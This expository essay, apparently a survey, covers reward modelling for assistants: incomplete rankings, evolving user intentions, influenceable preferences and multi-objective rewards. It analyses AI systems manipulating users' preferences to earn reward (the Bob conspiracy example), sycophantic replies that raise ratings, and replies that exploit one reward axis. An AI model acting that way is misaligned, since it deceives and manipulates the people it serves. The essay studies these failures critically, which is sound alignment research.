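A system could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in the cycle, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgement is therefore violated with probability 1/n or more, which is a third or more for a cycle of three.

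Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions, such as how to allocate medical care, shouldn't use complete rankings. Some philosophers would give up one of the principles instead, but he considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people still disagree about it. The theorems have little bearing on restaurants, but his interpretation of annotators' hesitation is relevant. He notes that existing systems treat "I can't choose" either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good, when the person may be torn between them.

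### The assistant still has to reply

The assistant has to send some reply even if the user's ranking is incomplete. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that methods with several objectives therefore only postpone the problem. When the system acts, it has to apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person, and people can't review every decision.

For a minor choice, an arbitrary pick may be fine. Sen distinguished an option that is at least as good as all the others from one that no other option beats. Both restaurants meet the second standard, so the assistant could reasonably book either, and a score that happens to favour one does little harm.

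A single score even has an advantage when the assistant makes several choices in a row. Suppose it has booked the quiet restaurant with dessert. Switching to the lively one seems acceptable, since neither is better. Switching from there to the quiet restaurant without dessert seems acceptable too, but the user has now lost a dessert and gained nothing. An assistant that never accepts a lower score can't make this mistake. An assistant that uses several utility functions needs another safeguard, such as Broome's advice to stick to an earlier decision unless the decision-maker now rejects it.

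An arbitrary pick is harder to defend for Sartre's student, or for a user choosing between two careers. Wang considers two alternatives. The agent could resolve the choice by changing its own objectives, but he thinks current systems can't do this as people do, and that it would be risky if they could. It could also hand the decision to a person, but that doesn't work when there is no time to ask, as in driving.

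An assistant in a conversation usually has time to describe both restaurants, explain what the choice depends on and let the user decide. Unlike a clarifying question, this doesn't assume that the user already has an answer.

As with the shortlist for the six guests, a single score per response can rank the reply that offers both restaurants above the others. The scores for the two bookings would still misrepresent the user's view of the restaurants, but this does no harm as long as both are clearly lower than the score for that reply.

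A reward model would learn such scores only if annotators favoured replies that leave hard choices open, but not replies that avoid easy ones. If annotators always favour decisive replies, the assistant will learn to book the quiet restaurant without asking. A user with no preference may well accept the booking, and the record will look the same as if they had wanted a quiet restaurant.

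## Intentions revised during the conversation

A user with no preference between two restaurants may form one while talking to the assistant. Other users drop a preference they already had, like the one who moved the dinner from Friday to Saturday. Not every new message changes an intention, so scoring has to treat different kinds of message differently.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe a request as a task with a set of details, which the user can update in three ways:

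- The user discloses a detail. "One of us is vegan" is news to the assistant, but the user needed vegan food all along.
- The user revises a detail. "Make it Saturday" keeps the task and replaces one value.
- The user switches task. "Now find us a taxi there" replaces the task, while the date, the address and the number of people carry over.

A user can also change their mind because of what the assistant said. The assistant might mention that Saturday has live music, or falsely claim that Friday is full. The user may reply "make it Saturday" in either case, and might have written the same words unprompted.

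Only disclosure leaves the intention unchanged, but the message alone doesn't always show what happened. A user who writes "Sorry, Saturday" may have changed plans, or may have wanted Saturday from the start and mistyped the day. Some people also just answer differently the second time, as the annotators with unstable ratings did.

### Scoring the Friday booking

Suppose the user asks for dinner on Friday, and at turn two the assistant can make either a non-refundable booking or a flexible one. The non-refundable booking is worth 1 if dinner is on Friday and 0 otherwise. The flexible booking costs a little more, but the user can move it, so it is worth 0.9 whatever the day. At turn three the user changes to Saturday.

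| Booking at turn two | By the intention at turn two | By the final intention | Total over turns two and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-refundable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| flexible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The non-refundable booking is the better choice given what the user wanted at turn two, but the worse one given what they wanted in the end. Both numbers measure how well the booking fits the user's intention, so that standard must also specify the point in the conversation at which the intention is taken. The terrace also had two values, one for dry weather and one for wet, but an assistant can check the forecast before it books. It has no similar way to find out what the user will want at turn three.

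If responses are scored by what the user intended at the time, the assistant is judged only on what it could have known, but it has no reason to allow for a change of plan. Scoring by the final intention seems unfair in a single conversation, though over many conversations the assistant learns from it how often plans change. If 5% of users move the day, the non-refundable booking averages 0.95 and is the better choice. If 20% do, it averages 0.80 and the flexible booking is better.

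The last column gives the sum of the booking's scores at each turn, judged by the user's intention at that turn. This total depends on how long the user takes to change the day. If the Friday plan had lasted ten turns after the booking instead of one, the non-refundable booking would have the higher total, 10 against 9.9, even though it leaves six people without a table on Saturday.

A user's latest intention doesn't always deserve priority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Ordering the food would follow her latest intention but go against her first. Her first request was specifically about what to do in this situation, so her change of mind doesn't settle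 which intention the assistant should follow.

Training methods for conversations mostly give each simulated user one fixed goal, as CollabLLM does, which avoids having to choose the point in the conversation from which to take the user's intention. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives each conversation one score: task success minus a small penalty for the user's effort. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also starts from one score per conversation, but divides it among the turns according to how much each seems to have contributed. If the goal changes and the outcome scores 0, one version of this method gives every turn 0, including a turn that did exactly what the user wanted at the time.

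### Do assistants keep up?

Tack and colleagues tested whether models follow an intention that changes. They built each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark question with a known answer. One such question asks for the name of an ancient village in a US historic landmark that dates back to 1350. A language model separates the task (name the village) from the details (such as the date). It then invents a wrong value for the user to correct later, such as 1400, and an earlier task on the same subject, such as finding the length of the landmark's trail. A program spreads these updates over several turns and makes sure the conversation ends with the original question, so the final answer can be graded against the original answer key.

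The main test had six updates in up to seven turns: two disclosures, two revisions and two switches of task. Four of the six changed the intention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models, first with the whole question in one message and then with the updates.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
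| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Nearly every score fell. The software test had only 50 tasks, so GPT 5.5's drop from 86% to 80% amounts to three tasks.

The zeros reflect the limit on tool calls as much as how well the models followed the user. Software agents work through tool calls, such as searching a file or running a test, and most models could make 100 per turn. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit. Fewer than 4% of calls were spent running or editing code, and nearly all the rest were spent looking around. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero, probably for the same reason. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which hit the limit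 more readily, were given 200 calls per turn and solved 76% and 72% of the tasks.

GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.1 both handled revised details better than switches of task. With two revisions and no other updates, GPT 5.5 got 97% of the maths problems right, compared with 87.5% after two switches. When asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT 5.1 scored 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. The length of the conversation alone did little harm. GPT 5.1 scored 87% in four-turn maths conversations and 87.5% when three repeated messages extended them to seven turns, but 82% when the extra turns contained real updates.

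*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found larger losses. Its simulated users replace details and withdraw requirements during the conversation. The test includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the mark. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 18% of 125 tasks, down from 59% when the final request came in a single message, and GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%. The other six models fell by similar amounts. About a third of the tasks have graded marks, where full marks are rare, so even a very good model would score well below 100%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger models, which may do better.

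Again, length was not the main cause. In one comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation with no changes and 0.47 for an equally long one with changes. One exception matters for the dinner. When the task was to fill in the right values in a function call, much like entering a date in a booking form, one model's score rose from 66% to 71% as the number of changes grew.

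Working out the current intention is only part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues gave one model the exact final intention just before it answered, but left the old conversation in place. Its average score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single message. Tack and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restated the current request at every turn. GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. Apparently, outdated material can mislead a model even when the model has a correct statement of what the user wants.

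These experiments tested what assistants do, not how reward models score them, so they don't show that a single score can't represent a changing intention. If anything, one result suggests that it can, because a single score per conversation was enough to teach a model to follow changes better. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on maths problems that changed during the conversation, and based the score only on the final answer. The model's accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on such problems and from 94% to 95% on ordinary ones.

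However, that number measured success by the final intention, which was the obvious choice given the test's design. The simulated users present their revisions as corrections, with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", so they never really wanted the answer for 1400. The tests also don't score earlier turns, so they can't show whether an assistant that booked Friday at turn two did well or badly.

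### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Suppose a user wants a table for six on Friday, but no restaurant nearby has one. The assistant can search further away or persuade the user to accept Saturday. If the score depends on the user's final intention, a Saturday booking gets full marks once the user has agreed, and persuading the user may be easier than finding a table for Friday.

Carroll and colleagues built a model to study this. In it, an action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's judgement. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the total for a conversation is

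Σ R_θ(s, a, s′), summed over all steps

where a is the action taken at that step and s′ is the state that follows. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ to use at each step.

Their main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a believer, and if it stops, he returns to his original views. Original Bob gives 10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. Bob the believer gives −100 to each step at which he is left alone and 100 to each step at which he sees more. The totals for three steps, starting from Bob's original views, are as follows.

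| Who judges | System never shows the material | System always shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

If the system is judged at each step, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so converting Bob produces a net gain from the third step. If it is judged from the end, converting him produces a net gain even if there is only one step, because the original Bob's objections no longer count.

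Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles the last row, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters them or hides its faults can then get a higher rating by changing their judgement. The comparison relies on simplifications, but it fits assistants' known tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Bob has one cognitive state, θ, before a recommendation and another after it, and he would judge the recommendation good in one state but not in the other. Even if the reward model receives both states as inputs, it still needs a rule for which one determines the reward.

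### Eight definitions of doing right by a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a flaw in each.

| Name | How it judges the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| real-time | by the person at each step | it rewards converting Bob |
| final | by the person at the end | it rewards any change that makes the person easier to please |
| initial | by the person at the start | it preserves whatever views the person began with, and can still make them miserable |
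| natural shifts | by the person as they would have become without the system | it gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still push them into a bad state |
| constrained real-time | as real-time, but the system may not alter how the person changes | often the system can only do nothing |
| myopic | by the person now, looking one step ahead | it still rewards clickbait, and the system can't plan |
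| privileged | by one version of the person | someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | every version the person could become must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | often the system can only do nothing |

The "initial" rule can favor bad advice. This flaw is less obvious than those in the other rules, because the system seems to have no reason to change later preferences if they don't count. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Judged by his initial preferences, an assistant should urge him to write and keep urging him after he has come to hate it. The same advice follows from the "natural shifts" rule, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

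Having the system look less far ahead isn't a reliable fix either. This protects Bob, because the benefit of converting him takes three steps to appear. But it encourages clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead would account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A defender of the real-time rule could accept that Bob should become a believer, if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires adding up well-being over time and comparing the judgements of different selves on one scale, and philosophers dispute both. Original Bob could also raise his objection from −100 to −1,000 to prevent his conversion. Bob the believer could then raise his own figure, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

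Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument uses a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but wants once she has energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so those people would think it gets at least one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues accept that the numbers leave out something important, such as whether the change was good for the person, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for an assistant that handles all sorts of situations.

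Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a rule that gives each whole conversation a value, an ordinary reward can express it, so the difficulty isn't that one number can hold too little information. Like a single score for a finished reply, the reward comes at the end and can depend on everything before it, including how the person changed. The proof covers rules that use Bob's initial, current or final self as the standard, but it doesn't directly cover rules that restrict the system's behaviour across all conversations, such as ParetoUD.

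### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider it impossible for an assistant to avoid influencing people at all, even if Bob's case may suggest that it should. Their reason is that people form many of their preferences by acting and by answering questions. In experiments, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A user torn between the quiet restaurant and the lively one might well prefer the quiet one after the assistant books it.

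They propose that an assistant should try to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits on how the person changes:

- Inner coherence: it may not create much conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person should not much regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences may not move too far or too fast.
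- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape the person's preferences may not grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the assistant is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open. The flexible booking is a small example.

If the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob from Diana, because it depends on a fact that their numbers don't include. It would also rule out the false claim that Friday is full, but it would not rule out wearing the user down by bringing up Saturday in every message.

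Carroll and colleagues' objection to final reward also applies to reflective endorsement. The assistant has helped shape the person who judges, and Bob the believer has no regrets. Bounded influence is supposed to prevent this. At each step, it compares the person's average preferences with the assistant to what they would have been under some baseline, and limits both each gap and their sum. But averages can hide large effects. If an assistant is equally likely to make someone who would have stayed neutral love or hate a political party, the average doesn't change and the measured influence is zero.

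The choice of baseline matters too. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education. They admit that a baseline without intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where the person's existing path is the problem. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences and how much change to allow, and they report no experiments, so their proposal is closer to a list of what developers would have to specify than to a method developers could use now.

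They also say that a system whose influence is slight and brief may not need such elaborate modelling. This would presumably exempt most restaurant bookings, but not an assistant that Alice asks every day what to eat.

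## Giving each response several scores

Bob's and Diana's numbers did not show how the two cases differed. Developers can record more by giving each response a vector score, a list of numbers with one for each objective or person.

Suppose an assistant scores restaurants from 0 to 1 on their food and on how easily guests can talk.

| Restaurant | Food | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| grill | 1 | 0 |
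| tearoom | 0 | 1 |
| brasserie | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| canteen | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The brasserie Pareto-dominates the canteen because it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on one. A user who cares only about food and conversation therefore has no reason to choose the canteen. None of the three remaining options dominates another, so they form the Pareto front, the set of options that nothing dominates.

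To choose among those three, the assistant needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns a vector score into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum. With weight w on food and 1 − w on conversation, the grill gets w, the tearoom gets 1 − w and the brasserie gets 0.4. The brasserie can't come first whatever the weights, because either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. If it scored 0.6 on both food and conversation, it would come first for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

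Taking the lower of the two scores picks the brasserie, which gets 0.4 while the other two restaurants get 0. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to recommend each restaurant before training, and β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1. The ideal trained assistant then recommends the brasserie 96% of the time under the lower-score rule and 16% of the time under equal weights. If β is 0.01, the rate under equal weights falls to about once in 44,000 replies.

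Taking the lower of two scores still gives a single number, so the brasserie is a problem for weighted sums, not for single scores in general. But if a developer subtracts 1 from every food score, the lower scores become 0 for the grill, −1 for the tearoom and −0.6 for the brasserie, and the grill wins. Bradley–Terry training does not determine that constant, so taking the lower score makes sense only if both scores have a common zero, as ratings on a fixed scale might. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking by weighted sum, but doubling all the food scores has the same effect as doubling their weight.

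### Before or after averaging

An assistant that sends half of its users to the grill and half to the tearoom averages 0.5 for food and 0.5 for conversation. Both averages beat the brasserie's 0.4, yet every user either gets terrible food or has to shout to be heard. Whether this counts as better depends on whether the developer takes the lower of the two scores before or after averaging across users.

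| Behaviour | Lower score for each user, then average | Average over users, then lower score |
|---|---|---|
| alternate between grill and tearoom | 0 | 0.5 |
| always recommend the brasserie | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the first quantity the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return. The two are always equal when the scores are combined as a weighted sum, which may be why the distinction is easy to miss.

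The first column is right for users who each go out once, because one user's good conversation doesn't make up for another's bad food. The second column suits people who eat together every week, like the two diners who tossed a coin between Italian and Thai food. An assistant that receives one ready-made score per response can only maximise an average of those scores, as in the first column. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, a single reward usually can't express goals like those in the second column.

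### Is a single reward enough?

The best-known dispute about vector scores began with *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and its various abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Richard Sutton, who had proposed the reward hypothesis, was one of its four authors. The paper defines a reward as a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) accepts much of the role given to reward but argues that it should be a vector.

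Silver and colleagues support their choice partly by noting that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, as they miss the brasserie. The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Silver and colleagues also mention risk-averse utilities and say that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour.

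Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider this solution and find that it makes learning harder for an agent that acts step by step. Such an agent may be above a threshold at one moment and below it later, so a developer can only calculate a non-linear score once the agent has finished. The agent then gets feedback rarely, learns slowly, and has to keep track of its totals so far. These are real problems for a robot, but they hardly matter for an assistant that gets one score for a finished reply. The order of averaging is a stronger objection because it applies to assistants too.

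The two sides also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single number is just a vector of length one, and that compressing a longer vector loses information. It does, but the loss does not harm the choice of response if the rule for combining the scores is fixed and applies to each response separately.

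A further argument is that animals such as squirrels have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. Yet evolution produced all these drives by selecting for reproduction alone. In the 2021 preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward could in theory develop several internal ones, but think it more practical to design them explicitly. A reward model may similarly represent many qualities of a reply internally and output one number.

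Someone who favours single rewards can also argue that any choice between vectors already implies some ranking. An assistant that books the brasserie has in effect ranked it above the grill and the tearoom, and a single score could have led to the same booking. Sutton seems to have meant something like this when he told Vamplew and colleagues in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede part of the point. Their preferred agent also turns vectors into single numbers, but it does so internally, after receiving the separate scores.

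The argument seems right that some single score would have been enough for one choice under one fixed rule. But that doesn't mean the user has a complete ranking, because the assistant may have picked arbitrarily between options the user couldn't rank. The same ranking also may not suit the next user.

### When the weights are not settled

If the weights are known, permanent and the same for everyone, a developer can calculate the weighted sum once and discard the separate scores. With equal weights, the grill and the tearoom both get 0.5. Suppose a user then explains that the guests mostly want to talk, which raises the weight on conversation to 0.8. The tearoom should now score 0.8 and the grill 0.2, but a developer who kept only the two scores of 0.5 can't work that out.

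Weights also change over time. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, its developers have to redefine the reward and train the car again. With separate rewards, the car could have learned good policies for many weightings in advance and could switch immediately to one that uses less fuel. Learning these policies usually takes more computation, and the extra computation grows with the number of objectives.

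Separate scores can also help people check a decision. A robot could report that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of hitting someone. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that is too unsure about the right trade-off could hand the decision to a person. An agent can't do either of these things if it has only received the total.

Language models can let users choose how much each score counts. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as Rewarded Soups and MODPO, which learn several separate scores and combine them by weighting the scores or by interpolating between the parameters of trained models. This produces a family of assistants with different trade-offs.

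The drift-penalty formula suggests why finished models can be combined at all. Let p₀(y) be the starting probability of reply y. The ideal assistant for food alone writes y with a probability proportional to p₀(y) × exp(food/β), and similarly for conversation. Raise the first probability to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, then multiply them:

p_food(y)^w × p_talk(y)^(1−w) ∝ p₀(y) × exp((w × food + (1 − w) × conversation)/β)

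The right-hand side is the ideal assistant for the weighted sum, so a developer could train two models and serve every weighting without training a third. Interpolating the two models' parameters is an approximation that takes less computation but isn't guaranteed to give the same result.

A slider based on this formula works well for users with a clear priority. With β at 0.1 and w at 0.8, the assistant recommends the grill 98% of the time. Past the midpoint, it switches to the tearoom. No slider position makes it recommend the brasserie more than 16% of the time, so a user who wants a compromise would need a different rule.

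### Several scores from one reward model

A reward model can produce a vector score if it has several final layers, called heads, instead of one. Data to train these heads is hard to get. Comparisons are plentiful, but separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity are expensive to collect from people and less reliable when they come from another model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of head on one shared language model. One head outputs a single score and learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other outputs a rating for each quality and learns by reducing the squared difference from the annotators' ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

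loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) + Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)²

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts. A developer can then use the single score, the mean of the separate ratings, or the average of the two.

Each head improved the other. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The models were trained with 40,000 comparisons and the human ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset.

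| Head used | Model | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| single score | Gemma 2B | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| mean of several ratings | Gemma 2B | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| mean of several ratings | Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The jointly trained 7B model reached 89.0% when a small extra network chose the weights for each prompt. A 70B model trained on the same ratings reached 88.8%, but without the 40,000 comparisons that the 7B model also trained on.

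Zhang, Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to train assistants, and measured quality with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In one test, the ordinary reward model's score kept rising while measured quality rose slowly and then fell. With joint training, quality kept rising. The single head did about as well alone as combined with the ratings. So in this experiment the separate scores were most useful as training data, and the assistant could then be optimised against a single number.

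Their explanation is a theorem that a high single score guarantees a certain average rating, minus some constant. The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It assumes that the single score and the ratings are positively related overall, which is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness but not for objectives that conflict. It also covers only the average, so it doesn't distinguish the grill from a restaurant that scores 0.5 on both counts. And because the scores are bounded, a large enough constant would make any guarantee of this form true.

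### Comparing vectors directly

A vector score can also describe how responses compare without any of its numbers measuring a quality. In a general preference model, each response gets a vector, and a formula turns two vectors into the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. For A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), the formula is

log-odds of A over B = λ × (a₂b₁ − a₁b₂)

where the model sets the positive number λ according to the prompt. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If the first number is always 1, the formula gives λ × (a₂ − b₂), which is the Bradley–Terry model again with rescaled scores.

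If the vectors lie on a circle instead, the formula becomes λ times the sine of the angle from B to A, so a response beats every response less than half a turn behind it. If responses 1, 2 and 3 are at 240°, 120° and 0°, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, because 0° is also 360°, which is 120° past 240°. With λ at 0.8, each preference has log-odds of 0.69, or a probability of about two thirds. The Bradley–Terry model could only give equal scores to the three responses in this Condorcet cycle.

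*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this model for training assistants. The model computes one vector per response, so comparing a hundred responses takes a hundred runs. Models that read two responses together can also represent cycles, but they need a run for each of the 4,950 pairs. Four of the test datasets had built-in cycles, such as one where honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The vector model predicted every preference in them correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model got 50% to 63% right.

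On RewardBench, using the general preference model raised the accuracy of a 2B model from 74.9% to 82.3% and of an 8B model from 90.6% to 91.9%. Cyclic preferences can't explain this gain, because the test uses separate pairs of responses, which can't form a cycle. The results for trained assistants are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares an assistant's answers with its own, the assistant trained with the 8B general preference model won 41.5% of comparisons, and the one trained with Bradley–Terry won 38.6%. But the first assistant's answers averaged 3,249 tokens (word fragments), compared with 1,969 for the second, and after a correction for length its win rate was slightly lower, at 39.0% compared with 40.4%.

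The circle has a weakness of its own. If a fourth response is better than all three in the cycle, it has no place to go, since no point on the circle is less than half a turn ahead of all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors solve this for some cycles, but that no fixed length solves it for every cycle. Their remedy adds an ordinary score to the comparison:

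log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The fourth response can then have a high r. Training also starts with the single score and gradually adds the cyclic part. With Gemma 2B, this hybrid improved on earlier models by 1.23% on a newer version of RewardBench. As with the two heads, combining a single score with a vector worked better than using either alone.

### Training on several axes

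General Preference Reinforcement Learning, a method by Umer and colleagues, uses such a model to train an assistant, keeping the model's dimensions separate for as long as possible. The assistant writes eight replies to a prompt, and a frozen preference model compares every pair of replies on three axes, each a pair of numbers like those above. A reply's score on each axis is its average margin over the other seven. The method applies the usual Group Relative Policy Optimization adjustment to each axis separately, then adds the three adjusted scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Training then continues as usual with the sum.

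The optimiser therefore still receives one number per response, but unlike a standard score, this number depends on the other responses in the group. In the three-way cycle, each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three average zero and training favours none of them. If a group of four contains response 1 twice and the others once, response 3 gets a positive number because it beats response 1, and response 2 gets a negative number because it loses to response 1. Training can therefore encourage a response in one group and discourage the same response in another.

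A monitor checks whether training is concentrating on one axis. At each step, it calculates each axis's share of the variation between replies and compares these shares with those at the start. If the shares drift too far, the method lowers the weight of the axis whose share has grown too large and strengthens the drift penalty.

Umer and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

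| Training method | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary score, same optimiser | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| three axes with monitor | 56.5% | 1,600 |

The 14.6-point lead somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary version was already past its peak at the time of the comparison, and a developer would have stopped training it earlier. A fairer comparison is with the same method using only one axis, which reached 44.2%. The three-axis version scored 3.7 points lower without the monitor, so about 8.6 points of its lead over one axis seem to come from the axes themselves. By the fifth pass through the data, the monitor was adding 8.7 points. These results come from one base model, one set of comparisons and an automated judge. On a harder benchmark, every method won only about 1% of comparisons.

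The theoretical argument is weaker than these results. Umer and colleagues prove that their method rejects a reply that exploits one axis whenever its weighted losses on the other axes exceed its weighted gain. But this condition only restates that the reply has a lower total. They contrast their method with a single score that prefers the exploiting reply, but a single score need not prefer it.

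Adjusting each axis separately doesn't protect compromises either. The adjustment turns the food and conversation scores of the grill, tearoom and brasserie into totals of 0.16, 0.16 and −0.32. Within the group, the total is still a weighted sum of the two scores, so training discourages the brasserie.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested how well training on several scores works. They rewarded small models for correct, concise and clear answers to maths problems and compared nine established ways of combining the objectives. Five combine the scores, and four combine the changes that each score would make to the model. Lu and Jiang call it interference when one objective falls well below its peak while another improves.

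Across ten methods, including one of their own, they found interference in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. The model mattered more than the method, since 18 of the 19 cases involved two versions of Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, only the plain weighted sum had the problem. In a summarisation task, the model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the article but covered almost none of it.

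Training can be unstable with one objective too, so Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on each objective alone.

| Rewarded for | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| accuracy | 53.5% |
| clarity | 13.4% |
| conciseness | 0% |
| all three, equally weighted | 35.9% |

Training on all three objectives still helped a great deal, since accuracy started at about 2%. But accuracy then fell 14 points from its peak, compared with 6 points when it was the only objective.

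Lu and Jiang derive a rule for what a small training step does to an objective:

change in objective ≈ step size × covariance between objective and total score

The covariance is positive if replies that score well on the objective also tend to have high totals. It depends on the mix of replies the model currently writes, so the average score on an objective can rise and then fall while the weights stay the same. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6. At first, 80% of replies are long and wrong, 10% are long and correct, and 10% are short and wrong. The covariance for accuracy is 0.03, so accuracy rises. Once the long, wrong replies have disappeared and the other two kinds are equally common, the covariance is −0.05, so accuracy falls.

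The measurements don't support this explanation of the maths results. Accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The rule fits better in an instruction-following task, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower than it began. Lu and Jiang suggest that what the rule doesn't explain depends on properties of the model, since the rule describes only a single step.

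The paper's own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. In the best setting, final accuracy on the maths problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and the conciseness score had dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. Separate scores let the developer see the decline and gave them something to adjust, but someone still had to decide how much conciseness to give up. The method also failed to prevent the four-token summaries.

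### Who picks the dimensions, and what they can express

Somebody has to decide what the scores measure. Scores for food and conversation don't measure whether a guest in a wheelchair can get in, and changing their weights won't add that information. A general preference model learns its own axes, but only from the comparisons it receives. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a quality the preference model doesn't represent.

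How a developer divides up the objectives also affects the result. If every score has the same weight, splitting "food" into "starters" and "mains" doubles its influence, much as extra shades of green helped red win under the Borda count. Vamplew and colleagues note that the engineers who make these decisions are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not bear the consequences. The researchers want others to be able to review the trade-offs and change them after deployment. Changing a weight can be quick, but adding a forgotten objective may mean changing the system itself.

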